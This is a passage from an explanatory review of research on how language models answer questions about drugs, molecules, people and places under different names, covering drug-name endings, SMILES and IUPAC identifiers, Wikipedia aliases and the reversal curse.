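| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 24% | 32% | 38% | 6% |
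| Meditron3, multiple choice | 23% | 31% | 37% | 8% |
| OLMo 3, open | 26% | 12% | 51% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, open | 29% | 17% | 40% | 15% |
| Meditron3, open | 15% | 6% | 73% | 7% |

In the multiple-choice test, the models got the answer from the ending of a drug's name at least as often as from the whole name. Meditron3's results on this test are almost identical to Qwen2.5's, so the extra medical training doesn't seem to have replaced the shortcut with knowledge of individual drugs.

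Ai2, the institute that developed OLMo, takes the "no signal" category to mean that the model's answers gave no real evidence it had learned about the drug. This interpretation fits OLMo's multiple-choice results, where it chose the right definition for 21% of these drugs, no better than guessing among four options. It doesn't fit Meditron3's open results, because that model answered "Yes" for almost everything, real or invented. A "No" in the open test is also ambiguous, since a model could have learned a lot about a drug and still answer "No" because it classes the drug as unsuitable for the condition.

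The list also over-represents obscure drugs, because it includes one drug for each ending regardless of how widely doctors use that drug. Of the 653 drugs, 243 appear fewer than 1,000 times in OLMo's training data, including 37 that never appear. The "no signal" shares would probably be lower for the drugs that patients usually ask about.

The shortcut works well for questions about a drug's class. OLMo chose the right definition for 74% of affix-driven drugs and 76% of whole-name drugs. In the open test, which asked about treatment, it treated 59% of affix-driven drugs as real, compared with 70% of whole-name drugs.

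Because OLMo's training data is public, Mo and colleagues could compare the scores with how often each drug's name occurs in it. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More frequent drugs had slightly higher whole-name scores in both tests (0.17 in multiple choice and 0.19 in the open test). They also had lower affix scores in multiple choice (−0.21). In the open test, the affix correlation was not statistically significant (−0.06), but more frequent drugs had lower stem scores (−0.22). Ai2's summary that answers about rarer drugs depend more on the ending therefore holds for only one of the two tests. All of the correlations are weak, and they exclude the drugs with no signal.

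All three models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, and developers of the leading commercial models often don't provide them. A larger model has probably learned more about individual drugs, which would raise its whole-name scores. But larger models were also more likely to follow the endings of invented drugs in the multiple-choice test, so a larger model may have learned more about both individual drugs and name endings.

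### Mistakes about related drugs

Relying on a drug name's ending becomes a problem when drugs with the same ending do different things. Mo and colleagues asked OLMo 3 whether antazoline is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye. The model replied that antazoline narrows blood vessels but doesn't treat the underlying allergy, and it recommended antihistamines instead. But antazoline is an antihistamine, according to the drug database DrugBank. The model had described naphazoline, another drug with the same ending.

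Antazoline had an affix score of 2.27 and a whole-name score of −1.52 in the open test. An affix score above 1 means that invented names ending in -azoline raised the probability of "Yes" more than the real name did. The real stem made the model less likely to answer "Yes", which is consistent with its uncertainty about using antazoline for conjunctivitis.

WHO uses the ending -azoline both for antihistamines and for drugs that narrow blood vessels, so the ending alone isn't enough to tell which kind antazoline is. Antazoline and naphazoline are also combined in an eye drop for allergic irritation, which Lima Memorial's *Antazoline/naphazoline (Into the eye)* describes for patients. Their names therefore appear side by side in some texts, which could also lead a model to confuse them.

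OLMo made a similar mistake with the experimental cancer drug seliciclib, attributing to it the trials and effects of other drugs ending in -ciclib. It correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, two drugs with high whole-name scores. These four cases illustrate the pattern but are too few to show how often the model makes false statements about affix-driven drugs.

A user can't easily detect the shortcut from a model's explanation. Mo and colleagues asked the three models to explain their multiple-choice answers for 70 affix-driven drugs. OLMo mentioned the ending in 3 of its 56 correct answers, Qwen2.5 in 3 of 51, and Meditron3 in 1 of 65. With invented names that kept the same endings, OLMo mentioned the ending more often, in 12 of the 26 answers that matched it, compared with 8 of 41 for Qwen2.5 and 2 of 42 for Meditron3.

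### Tracing the ending inside the model

Mo and colleagues used a method called activation patching to find where in a model the ending affects the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

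The researchers ran the model on a question about a drug like dimicillin and stored the model's activations. They then ran it on the same question with a word like dimiglimto, for which the penicillin definition is less likely. They repeated the second run many times, each time replacing one activation with the stored one from the same layer and position. If the probability of the penicillin definition rises after a replacement, that activation carries information about the name's ending, and this information influences the answer.

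The names had to have the same number of tokens for their positions to line up, which left 168 cases with 56 different endings. In both OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5, replacing activations had large effects at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the question, in later layers. The model seems to combine the ending with the rest of the name early on, then pass the result to the position where it produces its answer. Patching in activations from a name with a real stem and an invented ending had much weaker effects.

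In Meditron3, replacing the activation at the last token of the name raised the probability of the right definition by up to 18 percentage points, compared with less than half a point at the first token. A larger effect at the last token is expected, because these models process text from left to right and the last token is the first place where information about the whole name is available.

Comparing categories of real drugs is more informative. For affix-driven drugs, activations from the real name had about the same effect as those from an invented name with the same ending. For whole-name drugs, the real name had a larger effect. Part of this pattern follows from how Mo and colleagues defined the categories, because patching activations late enough in the model reproduces the original answer. But they also found the similarity for affix-driven drugs in the early and middle layers, where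 the definitions don't guarantee it.

The researchers also trained a method to find one pattern of changes to OLMo's activations that controls whether the model follows the ending of a drug's name. Applying this pattern at layer 8 switched 76% of firm "non-existent drug" answers to the definition matching the ending. Reversing it switched 84% of firm answers the other way, while a random pattern did almost nothing. This is strong evidence that the internal state helps cause the answer, at least for invented drugs in one small model.

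### Chinese drugs with misleading names

WHO's endings are usually accurate, so models that follow them are often right. The names of traditional Chinese medicines are less reliable and can mislead a model that follows them. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* tested eight models from 2023 to 2025 on 220 medicines chosen at random from China's official pharmacopoeia. Most of the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and five had special training in Chinese medicine.

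The researchers first asked each model to list a medicine's ingredients. All of them got most of the lists wrong, and they often took ingredients straight from the name. For Saiga Horn Capsules, one specialised model listed only the horn of the saiga, a kind of antelope, but the capsules also contain nine other ingredients. When a name was no help, models tended to list common herbs. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but the same model included it in 153 of its answers.

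These examples show that models sometimes read names literally, but the researchers didn't count how often. They also didn't give the same medicine a neutral name and compare the answers, so they couldn't measure how much of the error came from the name and how much from a lack of information about the medicine.

In a second test, models had to say whether a list of ingredients matched a medicine. Half of the lists were correct, and in the other half the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients. Several models answered yes to every list and so scored 50%. One of them, a Chinese version of Llama 3, reached 82% when a search system supplied relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia, accepting all 110 correct lists and rejecting 71 of the 110 false ones. But the instructions used with the search system also told the model not to read names literally, so the added information may not explain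 all of the improvement.

### Informative names in renaming tests

Replacing a generic name with a brand name, as RABBITS does, can therefore lower accuracy even if the model never knew much about the drug. In the worked example above, replacing "ampicillin" with an unfamiliar brand name would have much the same effect as replacing it with "dimiglimto". The probability of the right answer would fall from 0.90 to about 0.20, and losing the ending would account for 0.50 of that roughly 0.70 drop. The model would fail the renaming test, but the more basic problem is that its original score overstated what it knew about ampicillin.

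It is unclear how often this happens in medical exams. Exam questions mostly concern common drugs, and Mo and colleagues' correlations suggest that models rely on name endings somewhat less for those. Medical students might also do worse with brand names, because they seem to be taught mostly with generic ones. *The use of generic versus brand names in (clinical) pharmacology education* (2026) surveyed European universities, and 96.7% of respondents reported teaching mainly with generic names.

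To separate the two effects, researchers could group the drugs in a renaming test by whether their generic names have a class ending. If lost clues explain the drop, it should be larger for drugs like propranolol than for drugs like morphine, after adjusting for how common the names are. Researchers could also replace one generic name with another, such as acetaminophen with its international name, paracetamol. Neither name has a class ending, so the swap doesn't remove that clue.

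## One molecule under its common name, its systematic name and its structural code

The ending of a drug's name indicates at most the drug's class. Chemists also use identifiers from which a reader can work out a molecule's whole structure. Aspirin has one identifier that can't be read this way and two that can:

| Kind of identifier | Aspirin |
|---|---|
| Common (or trivial) name | aspirin |
| IUPAC name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
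| SMILES | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` |

IUPAC names follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. "Benzoic acid" is a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group attached, "acetyloxy" is a second group, and the 2 means that the second group is next to the acid group on the ring. SMILES, a code from the 1980s, lists the atoms along a path through the molecule. C is carbon, O is oxygen, an equals sign is a double bond, and parentheses enclose a side branch. The lower-case letters are the atoms of the ring, which closes where the number 1 appears again. The code leaves out most hydrogen atoms because a chemist can infer them.

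A chemist who had never heard of aspirin could draw it from either the IUPAC name or the SMILES code and count its nine carbon atoms. The word "aspirin" doesn't describe the structure, so a reader has to remember it or look it up. But texts about headaches and heart attacks mention "aspirin", not its SMILES code, so a model probably learns what the drug treats mainly under its common name.

### Seven questions under three identifiers

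In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) built ChemIDBench to test whether models answer equally well under all three identifiers. They started with 3,025 molecules that have an approved medical use in ChEMBL, a public database of drugs and similar compounds. Removing salts, mixtures, duplicates, and very small or very large molecules left 1,553. They also dropped any disease term that applied to more than 2% of these, because a vague or very common answer would give little information about a particular drug. The remaining 897 molecules had a use they could score, and they found IUPAC names for 896 of them in PubChem, another public database.

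Dropping the common disease terms probably makes scores on the medical question too low. If "hypertension" was one of those terms, a drug for both hypertension and angina could stay in the test, but only "angina" would count as correct. The same rule applied to all three identifiers, though.

The models had to give each molecule's common name and the condition it mainly treats. They also answered five questions about its structure: its formula, whether it contains a benzene ring (the six-carbon ring in aspirin), and how many nitrogen atoms, rings and non-hydrogen atoms it has. Replies were limited to 40 tokens, and the models were told to give only the answer, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

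The seven models are open and date from 2024 and 2025. The two ChemDFM models are versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B with further training in chemistry. The table gives per cent accuracy when the molecule is given by its common name, SMILES and IUPAC name, in that order.

| Model | Condition treated | Benzene ring | Nitrogen atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8 / 2.1 / 2.2 | 76.7 / 94.6 / 93.2 | 41.6 / 59.6 / 70.3 |
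| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 22.5 / 3.7 / 0.1 | 70.5 / 84.4 / 81.1 | 5.5 / 21.2 / 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 / 1.2 / 5.4 | 58.6 / 86.9 / 80.9 | 33.3 / 65.6 / 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 / 1.2 / 2.1 | 57.9 / 80.1 / 60.8 | 32.9 / 38.3 / 53.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5 / 0.9 / 9.5 | 71.0 / 84.3 / 88.6 | 40.0 / 61.6 / 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.6 / 0.9 / 6.6 | 67.7 / 89.7 / 89.4 | 29.0 / 47.0 / 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 / 1.2 / 6.0 | 65.5 / 90.4 / 90.5 | 25.7 / 38.4 / 49.9 |

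Every model did far better on the medical question when given the common name, and better on the benzene and nitrogen questions when given SMILES. An unfamiliar identifier therefore doesn't make every question harder. RABBITS could not have shown this, because nearly all of its swaps replaced a common name with a rarer one.

Saadi and Wang also published the losses and gains separately. Qwen2-72B answered the medical question correctly only under the common name for 384 molecules, and only under SMILES for 2. On the benzene question, it was right only under SMILES for 215 molecules and only under the common name for 96. Its accuracy was therefore 13 points higher under SMILES, but 35% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Some of those changes must be luck, since a model can guess on a yes-or-no question.

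The other structural questions fit the pattern less well. Five models gave the right formula most often when given the common name, although none of them got more than 17% right. Reference works often print a drug's formula next to its name, so a model may remember it without working it out. No identifier was consistently best for counting rings or non-hydrogen atoms, and many scores were close to what a model could get by always giving the most common answer.

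The medical scores may also overstate what the models know about individual drugs, because many of the common names in ChemIDBench are generic drug names whose endings indicate the drug's class. Saadi and Wang didn't separate drugs with such names from the rest.

### Recognising a molecule without recalling its use

A model may fail the medical question under SMILES because it can't tell which molecule the code stands for. Saadi and Wang checked this by showing each model a SMILES code with two common names and asking which was right. A molecule counted as recognised if the model chose correctly against three different wrong names. ChemDFM-v2.0 recognised 576 molecules. It gave the right use for 42.7% of them under their common names but for 4.0% under SMILES.

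This test is lenient, because a model that guessed every time would pass on one molecule in eight. In a stricter version, the model had to write the common name itself. ChemDFM-v2.0 did this for 62 molecules, then gave the right use for about 25 of them when given the common name and for 2 when given the SMILES code. This is good evidence that a model can identify a molecule from its code and state what the molecule treats, yet fail to connect the two when it has to answer immediately.

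The other models provide much less evidence. ChemDFM-v1.5 named 72 molecules and gave the right use for about 14 under the common name and 6 under SMILES. That difference could be due to chance, depending on how many molecules it got right under both. The general models for which Saadi and Wang report this check named between one and seven molecules each. For those models, inability to interpret SMILES explains most of the gap.

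Adding the common name to the SMILES code closed 92% to 99% of the gap in accuracy on the medical question. This is unsurprising, since the model could ignore the code and answer from the name. In Qwen2-72B, the only model with reported results for the reverse test, adding SMILES to the common name raised accuracy on the nitrogen question from 39.6% to 62.3%, about the same as with SMILES alone. A model given both identifiers can evidently use whichever one suits the question.

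### The structure of one molecule with the name of another

If a model uses one identifier for medical facts and the other for structure, false information about one identifier should affect only some of the model's answers. Saadi and Wang tested this by pairing the SMILES code of one molecule (A) with the common name of another (B) that treats a different condition. The prompt described "the molecule with SMILES" A, "which is known as" B, then asked one question.

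ChemDFM-v2.0 answered with B's name 85.5% of the time and A's name 1.0% of the time. It gave a correct use for B in 32.3% of cases, not far below the 38.6% when it saw B's name alone. But when asked about a benzene ring, it answered correctly for A 95.3% of the time, about the same as with A's code alone. The other five models in this experiment also gave B's name in 60 to 87% of cases and answered the benzene question for A almost as well as without the false name.

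A chemist who asked several questions about such a mislabelled compound could therefore get B's medical use and A's structure, with no sign in the replies that these belong to different molecules. Repeating B's name is at most a minor mistake, because the prompt gives it as the molecule's common name. The combination of answers is stronger evidence of a problem, because no single molecule fits all of them.

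The researchers then asked five of the models directly whether a name matched a code. When the wrong name belonged to a molecule with a similar structure, the models rejected it only 17.5 to 43.1% of the time. ChemDFM-v1.5 had the highest rate, but it also rejected 34.5% of the correct names, so it could barely tell correct names from similar wrong ones. ChemDFM-v2.0 did better, rejecting 36.9% of the similar wrong names and 6.4% of the correct ones. It also rejected 84.3% of names belonging to molecules of a very different size, whereas Qwen2.5-7B rejected only 28.5% of these.

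The models chose the right name over a similar wrong one between 56.4% and 73.9% of the time; guessing would give 50%. They may have followed the false name in the conflict experiment partly because they couldn't tell that it was false.

### What the common name changes inside the model

Saadi and Wang also used activation patching, the method that Mo and colleagues applied to drug endings. They ran each model on the sentence "The molecule commonly known as … is primarily used to treat" with the molecule's common name filled in, then copied the activation at the last token into a run of the same sentence with the SMILES string instead. They used only molecules for which the model gave the correct condition a clearly higher probability with the common name than with SMILES.

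At the best layer for each model, copying the activation closed 76% to 138% of the gap in the log-probability of the right answer. A figure above 100% means the right answer became more likely than it was with the common name. Activations from a drug with a different use made the right answer less likely, so the improvement depended on information about the particular drug or its use.

This shows that the later layers can produce the answer in a SMILES run once they have the right internal state. It doesn't show exactly what is missing. The best layers were between halfway and five-sixths of the way through the models. By then, the activation at the last token may already contain the answer, in which case the researchers copied the answer as well as the molecule's identity.

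To see how the models link a molecule's identifiers, the researchers averaged the activations for each molecule under one identifier and searched for the closest match among the activations for the 896 SMILES codes. Starting from the common name, the closest match was the right molecule at most 2.8% of the time in any of six models, which is low but above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. Starting from the IUPAC name, it was right 13.5% of the time in ChemDFM-v2.0 and 15.0% in ChemDFM-v1.5, compared with 2.6% and 3.9% in the general models they came from. The extra training in chemistry seems to have linked the two structural identifiers to each other much more than it linked either one to the common name.

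### Translation between identifiers since 2023

Language models in 2023 could hardly translate between identifiers. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 100 molecules. None produced a correct IUPAC name from a SMILES code. In the other direction, GPT-4 did best, with 1.4% correct. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, which is strict because a molecule can have several valid IUPAC names and many valid SMILES codes. Ethanol, for instance, can be written as `CCO` or `OCC`, depending on which end comes first. Even so, an older program built only for translation scored 55% and 70% on the same tasks.

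The first large gains came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked models for the IUPAC names of 100 drug-like molecules and accepted any name that a standard program converted back to the right structure. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 10% at its low reasoning setting, 18% at medium and 29% at high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 44% at its highest settings. The older GPT-4o scored zero on the same test, so the more generous scoring doesn't explain the improvement.

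At its medium and high settings, o3-mini correctly named about 80% of molecules that consisted of a benzene ring with six common groups attached, but only about 20% of molecules in which two rings shared a side. This may be because the rules for numbering the atoms of joined rings are more complicated.

Runcie and colleagues also, in effect, ran a renaming test within SMILES. They asked for the number of bonds between two marked atoms, giving either the standard code or one that followed a random path through the same molecule. With the high reasoning setting, o3-mini answered 89% correctly using the standard code, but its performance fell by about 40% with the random one. The standard code always began at one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other was a useful clue, which the random code removed.

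By May 2026, GPT-5 could translate between IUPAC names and SMILES codes almost equally well in both directions, though it was still wrong more than half the time. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, tested it on 9,201 molecules that entered PubChem after the model's release. It correctly converted 43.7% of the names to SMILES and 43.5% of the SMILES codes to names. They ran the model at its low reasoning setting and without tools, so it could probably do better.

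These scores also underestimate how well GPT-5 reads the identifiers. When the model answered in MolJSON, a format the researchers designed that lists every atom and bond, its accuracy in the same experiment rose to 71.0% for IUPAC inputs and 92.3% for SMILES inputs. GPT-5 had evidently understood most of the SMILES codes, and many of its errors came from writing the answer as an IUPAC name.

None of these tests used common names. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) included them in a test of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. The models correctly converted between 44.5% and 78.8% of common names to IUPAC names, and between 29.4% and 56.6% to SMILES. Only 30 questions covered these skills, so the figures are rough. A model may also remember the IUPAC name of a well-known compound such as quinine from a reference page, which it can't do for a molecule that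 is new to the databases.

A model with access to software can use a program to convert between SMILES codes and IUPAC names, since the conversion follows rules. *NISPO* (2026) describes a program that converts SMILES codes to IUPAC names, and a coding agent wrote its first version. Common names don't follow such rules, so a program has to look them up in a database.

### Agreement between SMILES and IUPAC inputs

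A model that can read two identifiers for the same molecule may still give a different answer for each. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o3-mini to predict the product of each of 300 chemical reactions, giving the starting molecules either in SMILES or as IUPAC names. After a correction for chance, the two predictions agreed at most 1% of the time.

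The 1% figure is low partly because the task was hard. A reaction has one main product and a model can be wrong in many ways, so two wrong predictions will rarely agree. Yan and colleagues also report that o3-mini translated between SMILES and IUPAC names with only 0.3% accuracy, far below the 10 to 29% that Runcie and colleagues found for SMILES to IUPAC. Differences in the molecules, the scoring or the reasoning setting could contribute to this gap. Until someone reconciles the two results, the 1% is weak evidence about reasoning models.

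GPT-5 was much more consistent on an easier task. When Runcie and colleagues asked it to count the bonds between two atoms in 2,919 molecules, it answered 92.2% of questions correctly with SMILES and 82.7% with IUPAC names. It must therefore have answered between 9.5% and 25.1% of the questions correctly with one identifier but not the other. That is still a lot, given that either identifier fully determines the answer.

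Yan and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency by fine-tuning three kinds of small model on matched pairs of SMILES codes and IUPAC names. The training added a penalty whenever the two inputs led to different predictions. Afterwards, the models gave the same answer for both inputs more often, but they were no more accurate, because much of the new agreement was on wrong answers. A low flip rate is therefore a good result only if accuracy is also high.

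### Separate routes to the same molecule

Saadi and Wang conclude that a common name and a SMILES code give a model separate, poorly connected routes to what it knows about a molecule. The two-way pattern in their main results supports this, because neither a lack of medical knowledge nor a general weakness with SMILES would produce it. The strength of the connection is harder to judge, because most of the models could seldom name a molecule from its SMILES code.

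Their attempt to repeat the finding with proteins has the same problem, but worse. They compared gene symbols with accession numbers, such as P04637, which a protein database assigns to its entries. No model could identify any protein from its accession number. Adding the gene symbol restored most of the lost accuracy in the four models that knew the symbols well. The models had apparently never learned which proteins the numbers stand for, so their failure reflects only a gap in vocabulary.

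New information about a drug under its common name doesn't reliably carry over to its SMILES code either. Saadi and Wang altered four models so that they gave a false use for a drug under its common name, then asked about the drug by its SMILES code. They tried two editing methods on each model, and in six of the eight combinations the false use came up no more reliably for the edited drug's code than for unrelated drugs. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B with one of the methods, where the false use appeared for 21.1% of the edited drugs under SMILES and 8.1% of unrelated ones, so that model must have connected the two names to some extent.

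The researchers strengthened the connection by training a model to respond to a SMILES code as it would if the prompt also contained the common name. After this training, ChemDFM-v2.0 recalled an average of 0.87 facts per molecule from SMILES, up from 0.05, out of a maximum of four. It recalled 1.01 when the prompt included the name. However, they trained a separate add-on for each molecule, so training on one molecule did not help the model with others.

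Training on many molecules at once might help more, but the training data would have to include common names. *MolReps* (2026), a set of questions for training models to translate between ten representations of a molecule, covers SMILES, IUPAC names and images, but not common names. Training on it would mainly strengthen the links between structural identifiers, which chemistry training had already improved in the ChemDFM models.

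Reasoning models can also write down a molecule's common name before answering a medical question that identifies it by its structural code. Saadi and Wang tried a version of this with six of the models they tested, asking for the name first and then adding it to the question. It helped little, because the models named at most 12% of the molecules correctly. Adding the name from a database instead closed between 84% and 99% of the gap between SMILES and the common name across four kinds of medical fact. Models that can now translate many identifiers might do much better at supplying the name themselves, but nobody appears to have run ChemIDBench on them.

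## People, places and household objects under other names

The DJ David Guetta is also known as Jack Back. Unlike a SMILES code, which describes its molecule, the name "Jack Back" doesn't indicate who it refers to. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, it answered "DJ", but for Jack Back it answered "actor". Many people and places have several well-documented names, so researchers can test thousands of facts under more than one name.

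### Wikipedia redirects as a source of aliases

Nishida and colleagues took aliases from Wikipedia redirects and released the resulting questions as RedirectQA in April 2026. Wikipedia's editors often label redirects by type. For example, they label the one from "NYT" to The New York Times as an initialism. The researchers selected 33 types and sorted them into three groups: alternative names and abbreviations (such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder), spelling variants (such as "Nicolas Sarközy"), and typical errors (such as "Christian Ronaldo").

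The facts came from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and covered 16 kinds of information, such as a person's occupation or birthplace. To avoid ambiguous questions, the researchers dropped entries that shared a name, along with any alias that was also the main name of something else. This left 14,672 facts. Each fact had one version that used the main name, and another 15,888 versions used an alias, for a total of 30,560. The researchers asked about each version in two wordings.

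Ten of the 13 models have public training data: four sizes of Pythia (2023), four of OLMo 2 (2024) and two small OpenSciRef models (2025). The other three are Llama 3.1 8B (2024), GPT-4o-mini (2024) and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model (2025). All 13 models had to answer without looking anything up.

Changing a name flipped some answers in every model family. Aliases and abbreviations caused the most flips, typical errors caused fewer, and spelling variants caused the fewest. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Models handled long versions of names comparatively well, perhaps because these often contain the familiar name. Larger models were usually, but not always, more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. The pattern was much the same with both wordings of the questions.

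The most detailed counts come from a pilot study, in which the researchers added aliases to an older set of questions and tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs:

| | Right with canonical name | Wrong with canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right with alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong with alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The flip rate was 23.7%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 34%. Answers went from right to wrong over four times as often as from wrong to right, so random variation can't explain most of the flips. However, the pairs are not independent, because they cover only 4,292 facts and one canonical answer often counts in several pairs.

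The 608 gains show that Wikipedia's preferred name isn't always the best one for a model. Other texts may use the alias more often, or the alias may contain a hint. "Pepillo II", the alias that led Pythia-12B to the right sport, sounds like a Spanish footballer, whereas "José García Castro" doesn't suggest any occupation. A lucky guess from the sound of a name would also count as a gain.

### Separating a name's frequency from its bearer's

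If a model answers better about "Stevie Wonder" than about "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", this may be because the stage name appears more often in its training data. How often the man is mentioned there under any name could also matter. Nishida and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in the ten models with public training data.

They used software to link each mention of a person or thing in the training text to its Wikipedia article. For each question, they counted the mentions that used exactly the name in the question (the name frequency) and all mentions of the same entity under any name (the entity frequency). They dropped names with a count of zero, which left about 4,300 named versions for each set of training data.

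For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.218 with the logarithm of entity frequency and 0.183 with the logarithm of name frequency. The two frequencies are also correlated with each other, because every mention of a name adds to the count for the entity it refers to. The published figures imply that this correlation is about 0.56. One frequency might therefore correlate with accuracy only because it correlates with the other.

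A partial correlation removes this overlap. To find the association between entity frequency and accuracy beyond what name frequency explains, the researchers:

1. Predict accuracy from name frequency with a straight line, and record how far each actual value lies from the prediction.
2. Predict entity frequency from name frequency in the same way, and record those errors too.
3. Correlate the two sets of errors.

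A positive result means that models do better on more widely discussed people or things when their names are about equally common. The same value can be calculated from the three ordinary correlations. For Pythia-12B it is (0.218 − 0.183 × 0.56)/√((1 − 0.183²)(1 − 0.56²)), or about 0.14. Swapping the two frequencies in the formula gives about 0.07 for name frequency.

The table gives both partial correlations for the largest model in each family, with entity frequency before the slash and name frequency after it.

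| Model | All names | Canonical names only | Aliases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.142 / 0.074 | 0.148 / −0.009 | 0.146 / 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.141 / 0.049 | 0.125 / 0.000 | 0.151 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.064 / 0.083 | 0.113 / −0.032 | 0.065 / 0.114 |

Entity frequency had a significant positive partial correlation with accuracy in all ten models, whether the questions used canonical names or aliases. This suggests that the models don't store facts separately under each name, because then only the name in the question should matter. Training on text about Stevie Wonder under his usual name seems to help a model answer questions that call him Stevland Hardaway Judkins.

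Changing the name flips many answers, which should not happen if a model stored each fact once and could reach it equally well from every name. Models generally did better with more common aliases, even after the researchers adjusted for entity frequency. When they excluded aliases with ten or fewer mentions, this effect was weaker, remaining significant in OLMo 2 but not in the Pythia and OpenSciRef models.

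A model could still store each fact only once, or nearly so. It might keep a single record of Stevie Wonder's birthplace but often fail to recognise his birth name. Entity frequency would then affect whether the model had learned the fact, and name frequency would affect whether it could find it. Saadi and Wang's idea of separate routes to one molecule is similar. The correlations can't distinguish a single record from several partly connected ones.

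They are also weak, since a partial correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The software that counts mentions makes mistakes, so an entity's total count might partly correct for errors in the count for one name. That would make entity frequency look more important than it is.

Nishida and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-12B could match the names by asking it questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted only 33% of the true matches and rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average of 52%, barely better than guessing. Many of its flips may therefore occur because it hasn't learned that the two names match. But Pythia wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may do badly on yes-or-no questions even when it has learned that the names match. The researchers didn't run this check on the newer models.

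### The reversal curse

The description "the first woman to travel to space" and the name "Valentina Tereshkova" identify the same person, so a model that stored facts once per person should be able to answer questions that start from either. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" could not answer a question that started from B. This was early evidence about how models store facts, but it isn't a renaming test, because reversing the question also changes the answer.

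The researchers invented people and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 paraphrases, always in the same order. They then asked the largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, about the same people in both orders:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
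| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When GPT-3 was tested in reverse, with a description given and the name to be supplied, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training sentences. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated in both orders didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real facts that GPT-4 had learned in ordinary training. Asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time. Given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

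The celebrity result is open to several objections. The researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and they note that OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap, so that explanation is less likely. The parents' names are much rarer than their children's, so the reversed questions start from an obscure name. The researchers also reversed only the pairs GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, so some decline was almost inevitable.

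None of this applies to the invented people, where the main objection is that fine-tuning on a few dozen facts may not resemble ordinary training. Berglund and colleagues point out that models easily reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt. The problem is therefore in recalling what they learned during training, not in the logic of "A is B".

Later work traced the problem to how most language models learn, which is by predicting each word from the words before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence with A before B therefore trains the model to predict B from A but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the reverse link at exactly zero.

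A different training method can avoid this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one of the reversed tasks for GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also trained models on text with the word order reversed but the names kept intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts appear too rarely to turn up in both orders.

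A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still store a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words and compared their internal states for a fact and its reverse. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, correctly answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and BERT, an older model, correctly answered 86%. Both scores fell to zero if the training never hid the word that the reversed question asked for. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and in Gemma the difference between them looked the same as the difference between unrelated facts.

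Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two entries for the same thing instead of one. Their method could detect only simple (linear) relationships between internal states, so it could have missed a more complicated link.

### Renaming someone in a passage and replacing them with someone else

The tests so far require the model to remember the fact. Reading comprehension tests give the model a passage that contains the answer, so it shouldn't matter whether the people in it are familiar.

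Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced the name of the person, organisation or place that answered each question, changing it throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. The new name came from other questions in the test or public lists of real names, or was a random string of letters such as "Uqlcs". The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a model from 2018, on five sets of questions.

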